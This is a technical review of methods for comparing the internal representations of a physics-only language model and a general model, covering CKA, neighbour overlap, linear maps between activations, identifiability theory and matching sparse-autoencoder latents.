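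The method assumes that any reordering of the texts would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Gröger and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when samples come in groups. Tokens from the same document form such a group, so for language models, taking one token from each document or shuffling whole documents would be safer.

Shuffling sets only the bottom of the similarity scale. In the four-model design, the score between the two general models, G1 and G2, sets a realistic top because they differ only in seed. Suppose shuffled pairs score 0.05, G1 and G2 score 0.80, and G1 and P1 score 0.70. The physics text then lowers the score by at most about 0.10, and comparing P1 with P2 could show how much of that drop comes from physics models being more variable.

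### The dispute over convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that separately trained networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and researchers have debated whether such networks end up alike ever since. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are different shadows of the same world, and networks that learn enough from either will represent it in the same way.

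Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. They also compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the images. However, the overlap only reached 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement with some noise or as weak agreement.

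Huh and colleagues argue that each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer are left for a model that does many tasks well. A physics model does fewer tasks, so more are left for it. They accept that special-purpose systems might not converge, and that two models with access to fundamentally different information cannot. Their hypothesis therefore predicts little about whether a physics model and a general model will converge, even if it is correct about large general models.

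Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the original evidence, which came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions, shows only coarse agreement. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car may be the only other vehicle, and two models can agree on it for lack of alternatives. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap at k = 10 between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection, but it then measures agreement about broad categories.

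Pairs of models of the same kind held up much better in these tests. Six language models from different families agreed on how similar captions within the same category were, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This is encouraging for comparing two language models, but their agreement may be due partly to their data, since large language models mostly learn from overlapping collections of web text. A physics model would not share that data.

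Gröger and colleagues reached a different conclusion after applying their calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence they are converging in global geometry (the overall pattern of distances).

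*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. The paper builds a global score that ignores the size of distances, using the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. This score rose with model ability even after calibration. Requiring the lengths of the links to match weakened the trend, both locally and globally. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global result is less independent of the local one than it looks.

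Shi and colleagues also replied to Gröger and colleagues that calibration itself can remove the global trend. When a study calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, even if other layers produced the best score. Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger language model has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30. Calibration lowers their scores to 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model now appears less similar to the vision model than the small one does.

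They tested this on four families of language models, measuring how consistently CKA with vision models rose with model size (1 means it always rose, −1 that it always fell):

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend kept its direction in all four families when CKA was instead calibrated at a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last. This is fairly convincing evidence that global convergence is still an open question, but not that models do converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend. The results were also fragile, since for BLOOMZ at the middle layer, a simpler way of normalising the activations turned clearly rising trends into falling ones for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

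Nearly all of this dispute concerns vision models compared with language models, and how similarity changes as models grow, so it is more useful for deciding on a method than for predicting how a physics model will turn out. It suggests choosing the layers and the normalisation in advance. Shi and colleagues also found that a version of CKA that corrects for chance gave nearly the same trends with and without calibration, so it is a safer choice than the standard version. For neighbour overlap, they found that scores from collections of different sizes were comparable when k/n was the same. A comparison of 2,000 physics passages with 20,000 conversations should therefore use a k ten times as large for the conversations.

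### What each outcome would mean for single features

If the two models' global geometry matched perfectly, with a CKA of 1, their activations would differ only by a rotation, a uniform change of scale and a constant shift. A linear map could then map every feature direction in one model to the other. On that text, the general model could not have a feature that the physics model lacked, because such a feature would make some distances differ. Real models will score below 1, and the earlier example with 100 features shows that the score can be only slightly lower even when a feature is missing.

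If the models agree only on neighbours, features may still correspond one to one. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model how this could happen. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with some noise added to each activation. The input alone determines which features are present, but each network has its own directions and strengths for them. They prove that if the directions are close enough to perpendicular and the noise is small, two texts are neighbours roughly when they share enough features. Texts will then have similar neighbours in every such network, but differences in strength can change the larger distances, much as in the example where CKA fell to 0.73.

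In that case, it would make sense to match latents by which texts they fire on, and to put less trust in comparisons of their directions. But the theory assumes that every network represents the same features of a given text. That assumption is reasonable for explaining why large general models agree, but whether it holds for a physics model is what the comparison is meant to test.

If the agreement is only coarse, both models might separate apologies from equations but organise apologies differently. One might group them by formality, and the other by what the apology is for. A latent for apologies in general could then have a match in the other model even though latents for particular kinds of apology did not. Many of those narrow latents would look exclusive to one model, although the other represents apologies too. Researchers should therefore look for a broader latent in the other model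 that covers the same texts before reporting a narrow latent as exclusive.

### Controlled experiments on shared data

The most direct evidence about training data comes from Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained many pairs of small networks and controlled how much the two networks in each pair had in common. The networks were image classifiers, variational autoencoders (which compress an image and then rebuild it) and language models. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture. They repeated each image experiment with ten seeds and each text experiment with six.

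In the first experiment, the two networks learned from the same kinds of data but shared only a chosen fraction of the examples. For text, the researchers split a corpus into 80 blocks and controlled how many went to both models. CKA rose steadily as the shared fraction increased.

The second experiment varied which kinds of data each network received. Two image classifiers might share only some of their categories. Each language model learned from up to three corpora, from a pool that included children's stories, computer code, Shakespeare, textbooks and web text, and the experimenters chose how many corpora each pair of models shared. Li, Vu and colleagues describe this as varying the "task", but the amount of shared data also increases with task overlap.

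Another experiment used a specially made set of images of coloured shapes and digits to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the data. Both classifiers in a pair saw identical images, and only the labels differed. With the least overlap between tasks, one classifier learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. With the most overlap, both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA again rose with the overlap, so the task matters as well as the data.

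The researchers summarised the results with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Between the amount of overlap and CKA, it was:

| What the two networks had in common | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| data | 0.360 |
| task, with identical data | 0.566 |
| task and data together | 0.747 |

These numbers measure how closely CKA followed the overlap, not how much CKA rose. The middle number comes only from image classifiers trained on shapes and digits, while the others average over several kinds of network. We therefore can't conclude from them that the task matters more than the data for language models. A physics model and a general model differ in both task and data, so the last row is the closest match.

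For the language models in the second experiment, Li, Vu and colleagues measured CKA separately on corpora that both models had learned from, corpora that only one had, and corpora that neither had. These correspond to the physics text, the ordinary conversation and the newly written text in the design above. Pairs of models with more overlap in their training data had higher CKA on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Memorised passages can't explain the effect on text that neither model had seen. This effect suggests that different training data would make the physics model represent text somewhat differently even when the text has nothing to do with the missing concepts.

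The trend was weaker for some of the autoencoders, perhaps because they were too small to learn much. More surprisingly, image classifiers trained on two of the datasets became less similar on familiar images as their categories overlapped more. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to activations being more spread out when the classifiers had more categories in common. This explanation isn't very satisfying, because CKA doesn't change when all the activations are multiplied by the same number. The familiar images came from the categories that both classifiers had learned, so the test had fewer categories when the overlap was low, and the classifiers may have agreed more because there were fewer categories to tell apart. Either way, it's sensible to keep the test text fixed when comparing different pairs of models.

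The experiments were also small. The language models trained for 5,000 steps on a single graphics card, and the researchers caution against extending the results to production-scale models. They also note that there is no agreed threshold for a high CKA. Still, these are among the few experiments that deliberately vary the training data, and their results are in the expected direction.

The second physics model, P2, would make such results much easier to interpret for a restricted model. Suppose P1 and P2 have a CKA of 0.80 on physics text but only 0.45 on conversation, while G1 and G2 have 0.80 on both. The physics models' activations on conversation would then differ from each other almost as much as they might differ from a general model's. They would depend heavily on the seed, so a latent that looked exclusive to the general model in a comparison with P1 might well be shared with P2.

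### Layers and test data

Similarity between models trained on different data also depends on layer depth. Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 that the early layers of image networks learned similar representations from different datasets, while later layers did not. Huh and colleagues describe a consistent result from 2015, when Lenc and Vedaldi joined part of a network trained on ImageNet (mostly photographs of objects) to part of a network trained on Places365 (photographs of scenes). The combined network performed well with only a fitted linear layer between the two parts, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

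Early layers of image networks detect edges and simple textures, which every collection of photographs contains. The equivalent in a language model might be spelling, word endings and common grammar, which are also common in physics text. Features for flattery or bluffing probably need more processing and so appear in later layers, where these results suggest there would be less agreement. Nobody seems to have checked this for a domain-restricted language model, but the possibility is a good reason to measure similarity at several depths before choosing a layer for the dictionary. If G1 and P1 agree at layer 5 but not at layer 20, while G1 and G2 agree at both, the difference in training data has affected layer 20.

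Measured similarity also depends on the test data. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 collections of images, including ordinary photographs, medical images and textures. Two models could be similar on one collection and much less so on another. The consistency of a pair's similarity across collections depended mainly on the training objective, and little on architecture or size. A physics model and a general model normally have the same objective, predicting the next token, which removes one source of inconsistency. However, the study included only general-purpose models trained on large, varied collections, so it is weak evidence about a model trained on restricted data. A single score averaged over physics, web text and conversation would hide differences between them,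 so each kind of text should have its own score.

### Common and rare words

Even within one kind of text, models agree more about some words than others. Bangachev and colleagues gave common English words to language models and to text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They sorted the words by frequency and measured neighbour overlap in groups of 500. Overlap was consistently higher for more frequent words, and a simple formula fitted well:

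overlap ≈ a − b/√f

Here f is the word's frequency, and a and b are constants for each pair of models. One would expect this if a model's estimate of a word were like a sample average, whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Rare words also tend to have more tokens and a different mix of parts of speech, but neither difference explains the trend. It persisted among words that were a single token in every model, and within adjectives, verbs and nouns separately. Between two language models, the trend was somewhat weaker on several scores but still strong for overlap among the ten nearest neighbours. In a separate analysis of 435 pairs of text and image models, pairs agreed more when the less-trained model had seen more data, which suggests that that model limits the agreement.

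Noise could also explain a poorly matched apology feature. Suppose "sorry" is 100 times rarer in the physics text than in the general text. If the formula applies here, the physics model's error for that word would be ten times as large as the general model's. The physics model might have learned a rough version of the feature, and the error would make the match look poor. The factor of ten is an extrapolation, because Bangachev and colleagues used one frequency list for all their models and didn't test what happens when a word is common in one model's training data and rare in the other's.

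One could test whether rarity explains the poor match on apology words by pairing each one with a comparison word that is about as frequent in both corpora but has no social meaning. If "sorry" appears 2,000 times in the physics corpus and 200,000 times in the general one, its comparison word should have similar counts, and could be the name of a vegetable. If the two models match as well on the apology words as on the comparison words, rarity is enough to explain the poor match. If they match much less well on the apology words, the difference is more likely to involve the concept itself, and it is worth searching for a missing feature.

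## Fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's

A similarity score compares whole models, while a map translates individual activation vectors from one model into the other. It also translates directions, so if the map is accurate, someone who has found an apology direction in one model knows where to look for it in the other. A linear map takes very little computing power to fit, but the fit is harder to interpret, because a map can fail when both models have the feature and succeed when one of them doesn't.

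### Linear maps and rotations

Suppose we have N pairs of activations, each from the same point in the same text. Least squares chooses the matrix T and constant vector c that minimise

Σₙ |xBₙ − T xAₙ − c|²

Fitting the linear map T by least squares has an exact solution. Many researchers add a small penalty on the squared entries of T, which makes the method ridge regression and reduces overfitting to the sample.

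A stricter version, which also has an exact solution, allows T only to rotate or reflect, so that TᵀT = I. After subtracting each model's average activation, we sum the matrices xBₙxAₙᵀ and take the singular value decomposition of the sum, UΣVᵀ. The best T is UVᵀ. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compare models with both versions. The stricter version applies only to models of equal width. It tests whether two sets of activations have the same shape, while an unrestricted map can also stretch and shear them.

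The difference shows up in an example with two models of width 2. Both represent how mathematical a text is and how apologetic it is:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| full of equations | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| free of equations | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| apologetic | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| blunt | (0, −1) | (3, 0) |

The matrix with rows (0, −3) and (1, 0) maps every activation in A exactly to its partner in B. The best rotation is a quarter turn, which gets the equations right but sends the apologetic text to (−1, 0) instead of (−3, 0). The usual measure of the fit is the share of variance explained:

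R² = 1 − Σₙ |xBₙ − x̂Bₙ|² / Σₙ |xBₙ − x̄B|²

Here x̂B is the map's prediction and x̄B is model B's average activation. The unrestricted map scores 1 and the rotation scores 1 − 8/20, or 0.6, even though the two models have the same features. A physics model may well represent apologies more weakly than a general model, so the unrestricted map is better for finding missing features.

The direction of the map also matters. In the earlier example, the general model has the same 100 features as the physics model, plus one for apology. A map from the general model to the physics model can ignore the apology direction and score 1. A map from the physics model to the general model cannot reconstruct that direction, so it scores 100/101, or 0.99. Only the second map can reveal the missing feature, but the overall score barely changes, so it is better to measure the error separately for each of the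 general model's latents.

### Testing the map

An unrestricted map between two models of width 1,152 has about 1.3 million entries. With 1,153 or fewer pairs of activations, it can normally fit any pairing perfectly, including a random one. The map therefore has to be scored on documents that weren't used to fit it. A shuffled control helps catch mistakes in this step. It is a second map fitted to randomly re-paired training activations, and it should explain none of the variance in the correctly paired test documents.

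Shuffling is a weak control, because any network whose activations differ between tokens will beat it. A map from an untrained network with random weights is a stronger control. Such a network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, and that alone may predict much of the other model's activations.

Another test, called model stitching, runs model A up to the chosen layer, applies the map, and substitutes the result for model B's own activation. B's remaining layers then predict the next token. If B's predictions stay good, the map has preserved the information those layers use. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes a variant that fits the map to model B's outputs instead of its activations. This tests behaviour more directly, but such a map could produce the right outputs from activations that model B would never compute itself.

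Inserting mapped activations can fail even between closely related models. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, linearly mapped activations from Pythia-160M into Pythia-410M, which has the same architecture and tokenizer. They tested insertions on a multi-step reasoning task, from adding a small amount of the mapped activation to replacing the original completely, and the result was negative.

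Wu and Khosla use a third test that would suit single concepts. They fit a map on ordinary sentences and keep it fixed. Then they give one model the original sentence and the other an altered version, and measure how much the match between the two models' activations worsens. To test for apology, one model could be given "We regret the error in equation 4" and the other "Equation 4 contained an error". If the match is as good as when both models are given the apology, the map carries no information about apology.

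Pairs of similar sentences matter here because models are much less alike in how they represent fine distinctions than broad ones. Across 16 language models, Wu and Khosla compared how each pair of models ranked the distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when they counted only the closest neighbours. A map could therefore separate physics from conversation very well but fail to distinguish an apology from an excuse.

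### Models trained on the same data

Chen and colleagues fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model, with an extra penalty if going there and back changed the activation. Both models in each pair came from the same family, had the same tokenizer and had learned from the same data. The table gives the receiving model's average loss on the next token, where lower is better:

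| Activations mapped | Receiving model alone | With mapped activations |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia 160M to 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium to small | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 |

These are good results for such a simple method, though the map still adds substantially to the loss. GPT-2 medium has a loss of 3.08 when given activations from GPT-2 small, almost the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07. The map is limited because the larger model's later layers couldn't make up for what the smaller model had not computed.

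The same maps can transfer a whole SAE from the small model to the large one. One map takes the large model's activation down to the small model's space, the SAE reconstructs it there, and the other map takes the reconstruction back up. Because the maps consist of matrices and constants, they can be folded into the SAE's weights. Each latent's direction d becomes Td, and its encoder changes to match. For Gemma 2, the transferred SAE left between 21% and 42% of the larger model's variance unexplained, clearly worse than an SAE trained on that model. One reason is that the transferred directions can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. The same limit would apply to transferring an SAE from a physics model to a wider general model.

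Some kinds of feature transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change their content but keep their structure. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version (for example, at the last comma in a list) and semantic if it didn't. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural latents mostly kept their role after the transfer, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly, with few in between. Features for flattery and apology are presumably semantic, so a good average score would be weak evidence that they had transferred well.

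Rarity seems to matter here too, as it did for neighbour overlap between words. Chen and colleagues transferred directions between models that make Gemma answer in a particular language. Some worked nearly as well as directions found in the receiving model and others hardly worked, with directions for more common languages tending to work better.

### Models from different families

An informal 2026 test of six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, found that models from different families matched much less closely than models from the same family. A version of CKA corrected for chance reached only about 0.2 between families, against 0.91 between two Llama models. A topic classifier moved from Llama 1B to Llama 3B by a linear map was 97% accurate. Between Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B, a transferred topic classifier was 71% accurate, and a sentiment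 classifier did no better than chance. The cross-family maps covered only one pair of families, and the person who ran the test was new to the field, so I would not treat the failure as general.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, had more success, but only at the end of the network. They mapped one model's last hidden activations into another's and used the second model's output layer to generate text. Some of their 34 pairs of chat models wrote coherent answers this way. The text was better when the tokenizers overlapped more, and worse when the first model had fewer than 4 billion parameters. In early and middle layers, the maps failed almost entirely. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share an output space and that this isn't evidence of shared internal reasoning.

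One of their results shows why a successful map may not mean that both models have learned the same concepts. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 70 right and Llama-3-8B got 58. A combined model, which mapped Qwen's activations into Llama's output layer, got 68. It did better than Llama because Qwen's layers had already computed the answers. Similarly, mapping the general model's activations into the physics model could produce good answers about apologies even if the physics model had never learned the concept.

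Kim, Mun and Han (2026) get the strongest results for middle layers in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They give each model one linear adapter into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions and one back out, instead of fitting a map for every pair of models. Two small nonlinear networks, the same for all models, sit between the adapters and the shared space. Training rewards recovering a model's own activation, predicting the other models' activations, and placing different models' activations for the same text close together in the shared space.

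Kim and colleagues trained this shared space on four models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) at half depth. They then froze it and added OLMo by training only OLMo's adapters to match the average of the other four models on the same text. They also trained one SAE on the shared space, without using OLMo's activations. It has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. For each pair of models given the same text, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. This overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, including pairs with OLMo, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means that about 24 of the 32 active latents are the same, since 24/(32 + 32 − 24) = 0.6.

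That agreement is high, but the method encourages it. OLMo's adapter is trained to imitate the other models, so the overlap mostly measures how well OLMo's activations can predict theirs. If an adapter for a physics model were trained the same way on text containing apologies, it could activate the apology latent whenever the physics model's activations indicated the word "sorry", even if that model had no concept of apology. Without a comparison between two runs of the same model, it's also unclear how much of the remaining 40% comes from differences between the models and how much from small errors that push borderline latents in or out of the top 32.

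Kim and colleagues also tested insertion, replacing only the activation at the last token. On 72 to 88% of texts, the receiving model predicted the same next token as it would have without the replacement. Two different models running on their own agreed on only 59 to 67%. The loss rose by at most 0.07 for four of the models, and by 0.27 to 0.38 when OLMo was the receiver. This is a fairly easy test, because the receiving model's later layers could still use its own activations for all the earlier tokens.

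Kim and colleagues had also screened the models by fitting plain ridge maps between Llama and nine others, then checking how often a mapped activation was closest to the correct one out of 4,096. For four models, this happened at least 98.6% of the time. For the other five, which included Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, it never happened more than 4.7% of the time, and the researchers left them out. Even for the models they kept, the ridge maps explained only 35 to 44% of the variance, so picking the right text out of 4,096 is evidently much easier than reproducing the activation.

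I doubt that the five rejected models have such different features. Several of their maps had a negative R², meaning they did worse than always predicting the average activation. A map can predict the average, so a negative score on new text shows that the fit went wrong, perhaps because of a few enormous activations. Better scaling might let some of these models pass the screening. A physics model that failed the same screening might also have been fitted badly, so failing wouldn't be enough to show that its features are different.

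Nobody measured how much training data the models in these cross-family tests shared; all are general-purpose models that probably learned from much of the same web text. The results suggest that different architectures alone don't prevent a good linear map, but they aren't evidence about models deliberately trained on different data.

### Word vectors from different domains

Older work on translation did vary the data. A word embedding is a fixed vector for each word, learned from the words that appear near it. Researchers hoped to translate between languages without an existing dictionary by rotating one language's vectors onto another's, for example English onto Spanish. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) examined a method that first trains a map until a classifier can't tell the mapped English vectors from real Spanish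 ones. Pairs of English and Spanish words that are now each other's nearest neighbours become a small dictionary. The method then fits a rotation to that dictionary and can repeat the last two steps.

With vectors trained on the full Wikipedias, this method found a correct Spanish translation for about 81% of English test words. Søgaard and colleagues then trained new vectors on Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents, using 1.1 million sentences from each. When both languages used the smaller Wikipedia sample, accuracy fell to about 47%. When the English and Spanish texts came from different domains, it was close to zero. Because the corpora were the same size, the further drop was due to the mismatch in domains.

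It would be easy to conclude that vectors from different domains have nothing in common, but most of the failure seems to lie in the search for the map. Accuracy also fell to zero when both languages used Wikipedia and only the training algorithm differed, although the Spanish vectors were about as good as before on tests of word similarity. Søgaard and colleagues also tried starting from words that are spelled the same in both languages. Even this crude seed dictionary gave decent results in many of the mixed-domain cases. For three other languages, all with Wikipedia text, it made a dramatic difference:

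| English to | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.00% | 31.45% |
| Finnish | 0.09% | 28.01% |
| Greek | 0.07% | 42.96% |

A usable rotation existed in all three cases, but the method without a dictionary had not found it. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen. Without known pairs, the search can only match the overall shape of the two clouds of points. It tends to align the large clusters but mismatch the words within them, translating "aunt" as "grandmother" and "comedian" as "actor".

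Two English language models are an easier case, because both can take the same sentence as input. Every token they share gives a known pair of activations, so the correspondence doesn't have to be inferred from the shapes of the two point clouds. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) found that known pairs were often unnecessary for image classifiers, but it used identical networks trained on the same images. Søgaard and colleagues' results suggest that these are exactly the conditions in which matching without known pairs works. For a physics model, there is no good reason to do without them.

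An experiment with a French model suggests that a map can work even between models trained on very different data. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) compares the word vectors of GPT-2, an English model, with those of a model trained on roughly 90 million tokens of only French. A rotation fitted to a seed dictionary found the right translation for 69% of new words. The figure was only 25% with an English model that had the same architecture as the French one but had failed to learn English grammar. This is just one failed model, but it shows that a model's quality can matter a great deal, which is another reason to match the physics and general models on how well they have trained.

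Paired inputs can't add directions that a model lacks or give two spaces the same shape. With some known pairs, the best method of Patra and colleagues raised English-to-Korean accuracy from 5% to 40%, but its English-to-Spanish accuracy reached 84%. In the earlier example of two width-2 models with three overlapping features, no number of pairs would produce a linear map that works.

The choice of pairs can also produce a false negative or a false positive. If the fitting text is all physics, the general model's apology direction hardly varies, so the map never learns to predict it, and the feature will seem to be missing from the physics model even if it is present. If the text is full of people saying "sorry", the map becomes a classifier trained to detect apologies, and the physics model's representation of that one word may be enough for it to succeed. A reasonable compromise would be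 to fit the map on some wordings, such as "sorry" and "I apologise", and test it on others, such as "we regret the error". If the map still predicts the general model's apology latent, it is using something more general than a word.

### What identifiability theory promises

There is also a theorem about when a linear map must exist. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that predict the next token y from a text x as follows:

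p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible tokens y′, f(x) is the model's final activation, and g(y) is a learned vector for token y. Most language models have this form. If two of them have the same width and vocabulary and give exactly the same probabilities for every text, their final activations are related by a matrix. The proof takes three steps.

1. Take two tokens, a and b, and divide their probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)). If both models think "error" is twice as likely as "mistake" after "We regret the", this number is log 2, or 0.69, in both.
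2. Repeat this for as many pairs of tokens as the model has dimensions. If the differences g(a) − g(b) all point in independent directions, they form the columns of an invertible matrix L for the first model. The same pairs give a matrix L′ for the second model, which must also be invertible. Together, the equations say that Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. Multiply by the inverse of Lᵀ. This gives f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every text.

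The requirement in the second step is called the diversity condition. It's easy to meet, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. But the proof also requires the two models to predict the same distribution, and this fails when their training data differ. After "I'm so", a general model might give "sorry" a high probability and a physics model might not. Step 1 then no longer holds, and the rest of the proof depends on it.

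The theorem is not well suited to model diffing because it guarantees a perfect map only when neither model's final activations contain anything the other's lack. It also does not show that either model has found the true features of the text. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, but not to whatever produced the data.

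Two models can make nearly the same predictions without having nearly the same activations, even up to a linear map. A physics model and a general model could well make such similar predictions on physics text. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, does not guarantee similar activations. They construct pairs of models whose KL divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the token vectors get longer, while the average correlation between the two models' activations stays at about 0.001, even after the best linear map.

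This is possible because KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely tokens. If both models give "error" a probability of 99.9%, how they divide the remaining 0.1% hardly affects the divergence. But the proof above uses the ratios between the probabilities of all kinds of tokens, including unlikely ones, so two models can agree almost perfectly on what comes next and still arrange their activations differently.

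Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they trained an image classifier twice with a two-dimensional final layer. The two runs had almost the same test loss, but one put trucks between cars and ships, while the other put them between cars and horses. Such a narrow layer is an extreme case. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were more alike. Roeder and colleagues found that networks come closer to a linear match with more data, more capacity and longer training.

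A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. It compares the log-probabilities of tokens, so differences on unlikely tokens count fully. If two models are within ε on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the width. A dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0004 for a width of 1,152. Even two runs of the small image classifier were too far apart for the bound to apply.

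These theorems cover only the final activations and the token vectors. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to the middle layers, where most dictionary work takes place, as an open problem. The theorems also depend on what the models predict, and training on physics text barely constrains what a model predicts in a conversation. As with CKA, the best way to judge a map from P1 to the general model is therefore to compare it with a map from P1 to P2, the second physics model.

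## Matching features from two separately trained dictionaries

A linear map translates whole activations, so it can be accurate overall without showing which concepts only one model has. Comparing individual latents is more direct. We can train one SAE on the general model and another on the physics model, then look for pairs of latents that fire on the same words. This doesn't require a map between the two activation spaces, because it compares when latents fire, not their directions. The main difficulty is that SAE training is itself random, so many latents would have no partner even if the two models were identical.

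### From activations to matched latents

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train an SAE on each model, with the same dictionary size, sparsity and training text.
2. Run both models on new text, pair their tokens, and record how strongly every latent fires on each one.
3. Compute the correlation between every latent in the first dictionary and every latent in the second.
4. Use these correlations to decide which latents correspond.

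If fᵢ(n) is the strength of the general model's latent i on token n, gⱼ(n) is the strength of the physics model's latent j, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the correlation is

rᵢⱼ = Σₙ (fᵢ(n) − f̄ᵢ)(gⱼ(n) − ḡⱼ) / √(Σₙ (fᵢ(n) − f̄ᵢ)² × Σₙ (gⱼ(n) − ḡⱼ)²)

A correlation of 1 means that the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion. Because both latents are zero on almost every token, the correlation depends mostly on the few tokens where at least one fires. Suppose each latent fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million, always at the same strength, and 500 of those tokens are the same. The correlation is then about 0.5. It is also about 0.5 if the general model's latent fires on 1,000 apologies and the physics model's latent fires on only 250 of them, perhaps the formal ones. In the second case, the physics model has a narrower version of the same latent. Counting the tokens each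 latent fires on distinguishes the two cases.

Rare latents can match by accident. If two latents each fire on only one token in the sample, and it is the same token, their correlation is 1. With tens of thousands of candidates, some such coincidences are likely. Ignoring latents that fire only a few times helps avoid these matches, as does choosing each latent's partner on half of the text and measuring the correlation on the other half.

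### Best match or one-to-one assignment

The simplest rule for the fourth step matches each latent to the latent in the other dictionary with which it has the highest correlation, so several latents can share a partner. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment that maximizes the total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every possibility.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose these are the correlations between three latents from each model:

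| General model's latent | Physics: corrections | Physics: acknowledgements | Physics: units |
|---|---|---|---|
| apologies | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| mistakes | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| thanks | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The best-match rule pairs both "apologies" and "mistakes" with "corrections", and "thanks" with "acknowledgements". With a threshold of 0.7, all three of the general model's latents count as shared. The one-to-one assignment pairs "mistakes" with "corrections", which leaves "apologies" with "units" at 0.05. The total is 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.05 = 1.65, compared with 1.60 if "apologies" were paired with "corrections" instead. The apology latent therefore looks shared under the best-match rule but exclusive to the general model under the one-to-one assignment.

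The assignment can also change for reasons unrelated to apologies. If the correlation between "mistakes" and "corrections" were 0.79 instead of 0.85, "apologies" would be matched with "corrections", and "mistakes" would look exclusive to its own dictionary.

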